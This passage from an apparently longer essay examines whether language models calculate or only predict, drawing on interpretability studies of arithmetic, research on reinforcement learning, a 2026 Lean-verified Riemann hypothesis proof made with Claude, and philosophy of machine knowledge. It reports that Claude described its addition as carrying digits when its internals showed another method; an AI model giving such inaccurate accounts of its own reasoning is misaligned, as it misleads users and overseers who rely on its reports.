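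The best evidence comes from moving information between questions. Feucht and colleagues took Llama's internal result for "6+8=" and inserted it while the model was answering an unrelated question about months. Llama then tended to answer "February", about as often as it normally gets such questions right. The same substitution worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours. When they instead inserted the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. In over 60% of cases, the model gave the predicted number or that number plus 100.

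These results are hard to explain if Llama had stored the answers. A stored list of answers to questions about months would link "six months after August" to "February" without using the number 14. It would also not need to distinguish 3 from 15, since both mean March, but the inserted results gave different numbers.

The results were messier for days of the week, where the sums came out four too high, as if Monday were day 5. Feucht and colleagues had to allow for this offset when they predicted what would happen in the other direction. They suspect it arises because English has a settled numbering for months but not for days of the week.

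The researchers also tried steering, which means changing the positions on the circles directly. For "four months after March", setting the sum to 6 instead of 7 should change the answer from July to June. Such changes moved the answers as predicted, which is good evidence that the circles affect the output. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. They think this is because the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the network's processing, and Goodfire calls its explanation "compelling, but incomplete". The removal and transfer experiments don't have this weakness.

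Llama's mistakes also fit the account. The questions covered intervals of up to twice the length of the cycle, and the table separates the questions whose answer passes the end of the cycle from the rest.

| Question | Accuracy within one cycle | Accuracy past the end of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

On a circle of twelve months, moving four months forward from November is no harder than moving four months forward from January. But a model that adds first needs an extra step to get from November to March, turning 15 into 3. Llama often seems to fail at that step. It gave the wrong month for "twenty months after October", but Feucht and colleagues could still recover the correct sum, 30, from inside the network. In their tests on month questions that Llama got wrong, they recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. They did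 not study how the network converts a sum into a month, and all of these results come from one small model.

### 36 + 59 in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related but different method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", units that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features affected which others on the way to an answer, and tested the resulting diagrams by changing features in the original model.

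Researchers found that a language model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, starting from features for numbers close to those in the sum and ending with a feature for totals near 92. The other uses only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

The combination can give an exact answer from a rough estimate because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. Any estimate between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. An estimate of 89 would point to 85 instead, so when the estimate is too far off, we should expect an answer that is wrong by exactly ten.

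The model does part of this from memory. The feature that turns a final 6 and a final 9 into a final 5 works like one entry in a table, and Lindsey and colleagues compare it to the addition facts that many people know by heart. But the model stores facts about digits rather than the answer to 36 + 59, and it uses the same fact in places that look nothing like a sum. In a list of academic references, the feature became active just before the publication year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds a final 9 to a final 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. In a table of astronomical measurements, the same feature helped predict that an observation starting at 6 minutes past the hour and lasting 38 or 39 minutes would end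 at 45 minutes past.

When asked how it had got 95, Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found no sign of that procedure, only the same two paths as before. They attributed the mismatch to training, in which Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations but learned to add in some other way. Floridi and colleagues' phrase fits the explanation, which has the form of an account of reasoning but imitates how people describe theirs, though it doesn't fit the answer, which Claude calculated by a method the explanation didn't describe.

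The same methods revealed intermediate steps outside arithmetic. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answered "Austin", and features for Texas were active as it worked out the answer. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed, so the model used both a two-step route and a shortcut.

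There is also evidence that a next-token predictor can plan ahead. Claude continued a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the next. When researchers suppressed those features and added one for "green", they changed the line's likely last word. Claude still produced one token at a time, but its choice of earlier tokens depended partly on a word several tokens away. The researchers found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

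These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The examples show that a next-token predictor can work this way, but not how often one does.

### A bag of rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the internal workings of four open models, including two versions of Llama 3. They concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each apply to some sums, rather than with a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

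The paper's running example is 226 − 68. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a term is even, or when it falls within a certain range. None of these rules gives the answer alone, but together they can. The range from 150 to 180 contains 31 whole numbers. A rule for results ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and another for results between 130 and 165 would leave only the correct answer, 158. The real rules raise and lower scores instead of eliminating numbers, so the right answer is the one with the highest total score.

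To test the idea, Nikankin and colleagues tried to classify the most important neurons by the rule each seemed to follow, and succeeded for 91% of them. Switching off the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy more on sums to which that rule applied than on other sums. The drop was limited because other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons for several rules that applied to a particular sum reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply.

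They also looked at why the models sometimes fail. When the model got a sum wrong, its neurons gave the correct answer too little support in total. Some didn't fire for sums that their rule should have covered; a neuron for even numbers, for instance, might not fire for 226. The researchers had expected the wrong answers to come from sums that too few rules covered, but those sums had slightly more applicable neurons, on average, than the sums the model got right.

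The rules of thumb and the circles may largely be the same machinery described at different scales, although Kantamneni and Tegmark present their single algorithm as a rival to the rules of thumb. A neuron that responds to even numbers looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but like part of the circle of 2 when considered with its partner. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular features play a part in addition, but they studied four operations and many layers, and they regard the circles as one piece of something larger. They also acknowledge that they defined the rules themselves, by looking for patterns that people would recognise.

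Both descriptions count against the argument that prediction rules out calculation, whichever is better. Training fitted these models to text statistically, and they learned ways to work out one number from two others. GPT-J's accuracy still depended on how common the numbers were in its training data, so frequency can influence a model even when it has a procedure. The procedure may also be unreliable. Højer's description of models is apt in this respect, because a bag of rules doesn't guarantee that the right answer will always get the most support.

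### A remainder larger than the divisor

Finding a remainder shows how such a procedure can go wrong. When Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B directly for sums modulo various numbers, it did badly for most of them, including 7, 12 and 24, although it did better on the equivalent questions about weekdays, months and hours. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, gives 8 as its most probable answer to 15 modulo 7, followed by the correct answer, 1. Subtracting 7 from 15 once and stopping too early would also give 8.

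Larger models have made subtler mistakes. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, gave 59 as its most probable answer to 1025 modulo 57 when told to reply with only the number. The correct answer is 56, because 17 × 57 is 969 and 1025 − 969 is 56. Remainders after division by 57 can't be larger than 56, so 59 is impossible. A person making a rough guess might be further off but would probably choose a number no larger than 56.

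The error was part of a pattern. For the 56 numbers from 970 to 1025, GPT-4.1's most probable answer was always close to the correct remainder, and usually within three of it. For 1018, where the remainder is 49, it put 60% on 52 and 40% on 53. If the model were recalling stored answers, we would expect it to be exactly right on some of these questions and to miss by widely varying amounts on the rest. Errors that stay this small suggest a procedure that approximates the remainder. This is an inference from the model's answers alone, since nobody has traced such a procedure inside GPT-4.1.

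Training would produce a procedure like this because it lowers the model's loss. Log loss doesn't depend on numerical closeness, so if the text contains "56", the token "59" is as wrong as the token "3". But a model that can't narrow down the answer has to spread its probability over all 57 possible remainders, for a loss of about 4.0. A procedure that is reliable to within three narrows the choice to seven numbers, and spreading the probability evenly over those gives a loss of only about 1.9. Learning to calculate approximately therefore makes a model much better at estimating the next token, even if it rarely gets the exact answer.

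A good estimator would also assign some probability to each of the seven. GPT-4.1, which had been post-trained, assigned 53% to 59 and 46% to 58, leaving at most 1% for 56.

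## Can reinforcement learning yield results that are not in human data?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program marks each one, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. For example, a one-line program could have marked GPT-4.1 wrong when it gave 59 as the remainder of 1025 divided by 57. Pretraining doesn't use such programs, because log loss only compares the model's predictions with the text. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

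### How a program's marks train a model

For a mathematical problem, the program usually compares the final answer with a known one. For computer code, it runs the code on test cases. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. GRPO, a common training method, turns the rewards into weights:

weight = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The average and standard deviation are calculated over all the model's attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training program then makes every token in the right solutions more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these weights.

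The reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that this training still favours correct reasoning, presumably because sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than guessing.

People still write many of the problems, and often the answers that the program checks against. But the model writes the solutions it trains on, and a solution becomes more probable because it passed the check, even if people rarely write anything like it. A common human mistake gets a high probability in pretraining but a reward of zero in reinforcement learning. The resulting probabilities are therefore poor estimates of how people write, and they aren't meant to estimate that.

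With this method, if all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model would have to learn from these very problems to extend its abilities.

### The case that training only sharpens

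Since a model can only be rewarded for solutions it already produces now and then, training might simply make those solutions more frequent. Researchers call this sharpening. The usual test for it is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

and the score for a set of problems is the average over the set.

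Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one in 50% of attempts and the other in 2%. After training, the model always solves the first and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 50% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is almost twice as good as the base model when each gets one attempt. But the base model can solve a problem that the trained model can't, which only becomes clear after many attempts.

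Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark once both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On one benchmark, the largest base model's solve rate within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's.

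To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the school problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. There were 25 such problems for the base model, and it had written at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and are limited by it. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could extend what it was able to solve.

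*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines 29 school word problems that a small model with 1.5 billion parameters got right after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model got all 29 wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but it solved all of them when 64 solutions were sampled for each problem.

This is a clear case of sharpening, but the base model already solved these problems in 23.5% of its attempts. The result therefore provides little evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

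Du and colleagues also looked at what had changed inside a related model, and found that much of its improvement came from learning the answer format that the marking program required for credit. When they strengthened the same internal features in the untrained model, its score under strict marking rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The score rose much less when they ignored format. Longer training did improve reasoning, though. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

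### The case that training adds something

Sharpening can also mean, more literally, making a model favour the outputs it already gives the highest probability, which requires no program to check answers. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) compared this with rewarding correct answers. They trained the same models using either the base model's own log-probability or the correctness of the answer as the reward.

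On a standard set of 500 mathematical problems, one model scored 58.3% before training. Rewarding correct answers raised this to 66.9%. Rewarding probable text raised it to 63.5% at best, but the score then fell to 19.6% as training continued. It fell because every extra token lowers the probability of a text, so the model learned to stop early.

The marks therefore contain information that the model's own confidence doesn't. Yue and colleagues could accept this, because they claimed only that the base model produces the right solutions among many wrong ones, and something still has to pick out the right ones. Their claim is harder to reconcile with Mittal and colleagues' finding that rewarding correct answers also improved pass@k at various values of *k* on difficult competition problems.

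*KARL* (2026), a report from Databricks, describes similar gains in a model trained to answer questions by searching large collections of documents. After three rounds of training on biomedical questions, its best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in 16. In a related experiment, the researchers left out of training questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, and the trained model solved 37.2% of them at least some of the time.

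The improvement over the whole range from one to sixteen attempts is good evidence, but the 37.2% is less impressive than it sounds. If the base model had a 3% chance of solving each failed question on each attempt, it would solve about 39% of them at least once in 16 more attempts, without any training. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a question. Also, unlike mathematics problems, many of the tasks have no single answer that a program can check.

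Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They invented four systems of rules for combining symbols. In one, based on the Enigma cipher machine, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25, and the model adds letters in the same position, starting again at A after Z. For example, A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained models from three families on single operations only, then tested them on problems that needed two to five operations in a row.

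If the steps are independent, their probabilities of success multiply. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps 0.24% of the time. If training raises the success rate per step to 70%, the model completes five steps 17% of the time, although it has never trained on a problem with more than one step. In the experiment, the models' success rates on whole problems closely matched the product of their success rates on the steps.

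Wang and colleagues then looked at the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was 60%. Chance can't explain such a large jump, since a model that fails 128 times in a row probably has a true success rate below 2.3%. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations that they had previously done well.

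Cai and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of all-zero weights. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem, then picked 20 that it had barely solved or narrowly failed to solve. They fine-tuned the model on another model's solutions to these 20 before continuing with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. In total, the new versions solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had left unsolved.

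Some of that movement is noise, because 38 problems that the base models had solved went unsolved afterwards. A bigger problem is that the twenty example solutions, though very few, came from outside the model, so the experiment can't show what reinforcement learning does by itself. If anything, it supports Yue and colleagues' point that a stronger model's solutions can teach a model things that rewards alone don't.

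### Why many attempts prove little

At large values of *k*, pass@k becomes a poor measure of ability because lucky guesses can raise the score. Answers to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random each time would solve 23% of the problems in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024. Reading the solutions helps to exclude lucky guesses, but researchers can do this for only a few problems.

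In principle, even finding a whole correct solution in the base model's distribution shows little, because softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. The distribution therefore includes every possible text, including every correct proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that picking tokens at random would also eventually produce the right reasoning, given an astronomical number of attempts, but they reply that their base models succeeded with 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is well within practical limits.

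The choice between those two limits can decide whether training counts as creating a new ability. The model that completes five steps 0.24% of the time has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. With a limit of 128, it probably can't solve the problem, so training that raises its success rate to 17% counts as creating a new ability. The same training only sharpens an existing ability if the limit is 1,024, because the model could already solve the problem. Wang and colleagues and Yue and colleagues could agree on every probability here and still disagree about what to call the change.

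A right answer among a thousand wrong ones is also useless to a user who has no program to mark them. The reason the probability rose from 0.24% to 17% matters more to whether outputs are estimates. The model's own attempts and the program's marks produced the increase, while the frequency of such solutions in human text stayed the same.

### Which words training changes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided some of these difficulties by mixing two models token by token. They used a base model with 4 billion parameters to generate solutions to 120 AIME problems, and compared its most probable next token at each step with that of a version trained by reinforcement learning. Wherever the two differed, they used the trained model's token. This affected only about 4% of tokens. The table compares the mixture with other ways of changing the base model's output.

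| How the software chose tokens | Right on one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice at 4% of tokens | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The mixture recovered about 90% of the improvement from training. A single word, "Alright", recovered about a third of it. The trained model nearly always starts its solutions with that word, which seems to lead the base model to work through the problem at length instead of calculating straight away.

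Later choices contributed more than the opening. In one successful solution, the trained model wrote "Wait" just after a total and then checked for double-counting. But inserting "Wait" at set places made the base model much worse, so the benefit depends on pausing in the right place. Most of the changes in successful solutions were ordinary differences in wording, and it is hard to see what any one of them achieved.

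These results fit a modest view of what training adds. The base model can write nearly all of a good solution, and training mainly affects a few choices that determine how the solution continues. Given 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say their findings don't establish that training creates solutions the base model could never reach.

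### A proof that was in no corpus

All of these experiments use problems that people have already solved or could easily solve. An open problem in mathematics is a harder test, because nobody has written the answer down.

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous such problem. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on, extended to complex values of *s*. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann observed that the points in a certain strip where the function equals zero govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. He thought it very likely that all these points lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude.

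The proof came as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean dates from 2013 and spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking of their own work. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct a day after its release, on four grounds:

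- The formal statement of the hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several checking programs, some by outside contributors and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. It found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on.

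No document in Claude's training data contained this proof, because nobody had one. The strongest version of the claim about tracing, that an answer comes from a document that states it, is therefore false here. The proof's correctness also doesn't depend on the probabilities Claude gave its lines. Lean accepts a line only if it follows from earlier ones, and the checkers don't use the model's probabilities. The finished proof is therefore not an estimate, even though the process that suggested its lines may well have been statistical.

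This matters a lot because the proof is so long. Suppose a model wrote a million statements, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong. As in the five-step problems, the chances of getting each statement right multiply, so the chance of no errors would be about 1 in 22,000. A model can complete such a proof only if something catches the mistakes so that it can correct them.

People's proofs need checking as well. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that attempted to prove the same hypothesis. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

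### How much of the proof came from people?

The proof still seems to build on earlier mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, which describes the argument as "a descendant of Stepanov's". Stepanov had settled a related question about function fields, where functions take the place of whole numbers. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, described the proof as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Ruis and colleagues found, using questions about slopes, that documents demonstrating a method can influence a model's answer to a question they never mention. The same could be true of this proof on a much larger scale.

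However, AI did some of the earlier work that the proof builds on. Alpöge's timeline of the advances that led to it begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026. He also credits Claude with important steps. After Alpöge had found the right setting in which to combine two ideas, Claude proposed how to use theta lifts, an existing construction in number theory, in a chain whose length grows as the square root of the sum under study. Apparently no one had used them this way before, and Alpöge expected the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

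Someone who believes models can't go beyond human data could reply that Alpöge made the essential contribution. He worked with Claude for months and chose the direction, so the proof alone doesn't show what Claude would have achieved without him. It also doesn't show how much Claude's contribution owed to reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

Other results from 2026 involved less guidance. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*, which compared Alpöge's long collaboration with OpenAI's October release of 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new bound on the zeros of the zeta function while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The paper on that result lists Claude as the author, and a note credits Claude with the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation.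 Alpöge and another mathematician studied the result afterwards and took responsibility for communicating it. A Lean version passed the standard checks.

Anthropic describes the August result as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. That also describes most of the new mathematics that people produce. Human mathematicians learn from textbooks and adapt earlier arguments, and we don't usually conclude that their theorems were already in the existing literature. If a proof that builds on existing work doesn't count as going beyond the data, hardly any human proof would count either.

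### Tasks without a strict check

Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Many tasks are harder to test than a proof in Lean. *KARL* scored biomedical reports by how many points from reference answers they covered, a much looser test that was still enough to improve the model. Mittal and colleagues note that where quality is a matter of taste, the reward has to come from people's feedback, a model of their preferences or another language model's judgement. A preference model's reward is itself an estimate of what people would approve of, so unlike a Lean checker, it can favour a wrong answer.

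## Can a language model know something, and know it directly?

Lean can check that a proof is correct, but not whether the model that wrote it knows that it is correct. The contrast between statistical estimates and direct knowledge combines two questions, whether a model knows anything and whether it knows anything first-hand. Almost everyone who knows that Napoleon was born in 1769 learned the year from a book or a teacher, so their knowledge is not direct. A thermometer responds directly to the temperature of a room but knows nothing about it.

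### What knowing requires

Philosophers traditionally define knowledge as justified true belief. Someone who guesses that Napoleon was born in 1769 may have a true belief, but they don't know it, because nothing justifies the belief. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) describes the two main views of justification. Internalists hold that a person must have access to the reasons for a belief, so a student who accepts a theorem on trust lacks the justification that a student who understands the proof has. Reliabilists, led by Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as memory, even if the person can't explain how the process works.

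Under reliabilism, a language model could know a great deal, depending on which process we assess. Models recall a fact far more reliably when thousands of documents mention it than when only ten do. A model might therefore know Dante's birthplace but not an obscure poet's, even if it gets both right.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa has terms for this difference, which *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) explains using the example of an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill rather than a lucky gust of wind. Sosa calls apt belief "animal knowledge", which doesn't require understanding why the belief is right. "Reflective knowledge" adds that understanding.

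Hila argues that models have a kind of animal knowledge but no reflective knowledge. They can't examine why their answers are well founded or check those answers against the world, so in Hila's view they only pass on what people have already worked out. When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, which it had not done. This supports Hila's point about reasons. But the idea that models only pass on existing knowledge is out of date. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, and Claude contributed important steps to the proof that Lean's checkers accepted. An internalist could reply that writing down reasons isn't the same as grasping them, but would then need to explain what grasping them adds.

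Both views of justification assume that there is a belief to justify. Shanahan accepts that a model stores knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but points out that anyone who said "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" would be speaking figuratively. An encyclopedia can contain true and well-supported sentences without believing any of them.

Interpretationists judge whether a system has beliefs by its behavior, not by what is inside it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a version of this view on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. On this account, experiments can show whether a model believes anything.

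Some researchers avoid the dispute by describing a separate kind of knowledge. *From task structures to world models* (2023) grants that models have "instrumental" knowledge and asks how much "worldly" knowledge this can include. Worldly knowledge is based on internal models of how the world works. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains instrumental knowledge as statistical connections that allow useful predictions. It also reports a reply by Goddu and colleagues, who argue that models don't know anything in the human sense.

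*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can have tacit knowledge, the kind that speakers have of grammatical rules they can't state. One condition for tacit knowledge is causal systematicity, which means roughly that a single internal cause accounts for all the answers that follow a rule. Claude's feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 seems to be such a cause, since it helps Claude work out sums, publication years and astronomical observation times.

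### Do a model's words mean anything?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words get their meaning partly from a speaker's intentions, that language models have no such intentions, and that their outputs therefore mean nothing. If they are right, the sentence "Napoleon was born in 1769" would be neither true nor false when a model produces it.

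Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose Sita says this because she sees something in the window and takes it for the flying animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to mean the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what she said was false, because she meant the animal. They extend the point to words in general. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean the luggage space of a car in Britain, and they hold that the speaker's intention determines which convention applies.

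A common objection is that a speaker can borrow a word's meaning from other people. We can refer to Aristotle without having met him, by using his name as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that borrowing is possible. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, the speaker's intention fixes the meaning of her report. But they think such cases are rare for ambiguous words. A model that writes a new sentence about a bat isn't repeating any particular speaker, so it is hard to say whose intention it would borrow.

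The claim that models have no suitable intentions is easier to dispute. When researchers replaced Claude's features for Texas with features for California, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", so an internal state determined which state of the US the answer was about. A similar internal state might distinguish the animal from the sports equipment when a model writes "bat". That would serve part of the function that Hattiangadi and Schoubye assign to intentions, but they could reply that representing a bat is not the same as intending to talk about one.

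Models could still know things even if their outputs are meaningless, just as a dog can know where its bowl is without producing a meaningful sentence. The argument counts against models having knowledge only because it claims they lack mental attitudes, which include belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that readers can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what a model writes.

A related view treats a chatbot's outputs as fiction. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes Ruyant's proposal that these outputs are props in a game of make-believe, though people can turn them into news reports, dissertations or working programs. A sentence could then be correct within the game but false about the world.

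### Generation and judgement

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a language model generates text without judging whether it is true. They describe generation as a random walk through a network of tokens, in which each step depends on learned probabilities and nothing steers the walk towards the truth. On this view, the same process produces true and false text, and when the text is true, it is because the probabilities happened to match the facts.

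"Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence" compares human judgement with text generation in seven stages and finds a "fault line" at each: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and value. For example, a person who hears "say that again and see what happens" can recognise a threat from the speaker's voice and face, while a model that receives only a transcript may treat the words as neutral. The paper calls it "Epistemia" when plausible text takes the place of evaluation and users feel they know something without having judged it.

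*Beyond Epistemia* (Cabitza and Colombo, 2026) accepts this warning but objects to the comparison behind it. The human in the comparison has a body, a history, and colleagues and institutions that correct mistakes. The model is considered without its training process, search tools, users, or the organisations that decide what to do with its answers. Cabitza and Colombo therefore argue that much of the difference between the two comes from how Quattrociocchi and colleagues set up the comparison.

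They also think it overrates human reasoning. People often mistake correlation for causation, express too much confidence and fail to suspend judgement when they should. Human knowledge is reliable partly because people use written records, replication and hostile review to catch these errors. It has also always depended on testimony and instruments. Telescopes and databases contribute to knowledge when people control how they are used, even though a telescope doesn't see as an astronomer does and a database doesn't remember its past.

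This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it doesn't support the idea that the model itself knows anything. A telescope, for instance, doesn't know where Jupiter is. Cabitza and Colombo say that no plausible account makes current models knowers comparable to people, and they locate understanding and responsibility in the wider practice. Their reply changes the question from what a model knows to whether people working with it gain knowledge.

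Researchers can test the more specific claim that true and false continuations are alike inside a model. The calibration of base models already counts against it, because a calibrated model must have some information about which answers are likely to be right. Experiments on belief and name recognition provide more evidence.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single degree of belief could predict many different responses from the same model. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In one domain, the model read a patient's details and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf and considered whether a particular player was the hidden werewolf. In the third, it read descriptions of social science experiments and considered which of two conditions would produce the higher average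 result.

For each case, they asked for 16 responses: a probability written as a number, two judgements on five-point scales, and 13 yes-or-no decisions. Some of the decisions described the same choice in different ways. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% chance of having the disease. If it can take a bet that wins two points when the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, its expected gain is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1, or 0.2 points, so it should take the bet. It should also say yes if told to act above a probability of 33%, or if missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. In general, a bet that wins *r* points or loses one is worth taking when the probability is above 1/(*r* + 1), and the other two versions can use the same threshold.

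Smolin and Wilder assumed that one hidden number, *z*, lay behind all the responses to a case. They modelled each decision as

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)]

where *p* is the probability that the model says yes, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each type of decision. Because *b* must be positive, a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. A large *b* means that the model switches abruptly from no to yes as *z* passes a threshold. After fitting the constants on some cases, the researchers took new ones, inferred *z* from part of a model's responses and predicted the rest.

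For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of responses correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. The predictions also stayed accurate for a domain and a way of describing the decision that the researchers had left out of the fitting. For the best models, the probability the model wrote in answer to one question had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

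Weaker models were much less predictable. They were also less consistent when the same decision came in different forms, and often needed a higher degree of belief before accepting a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted, showed almost none of these differences.

By the interpretationist test, the most capable models have degrees of belief, at least about single yes-or-no questions. As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness or a particular internal mechanism can accept all these results and still deny that the models have beliefs. The experiment measures only whether a model's responses agree with one another, so it gives evidence about the belief component of justified true belief, but not about truth or justification.

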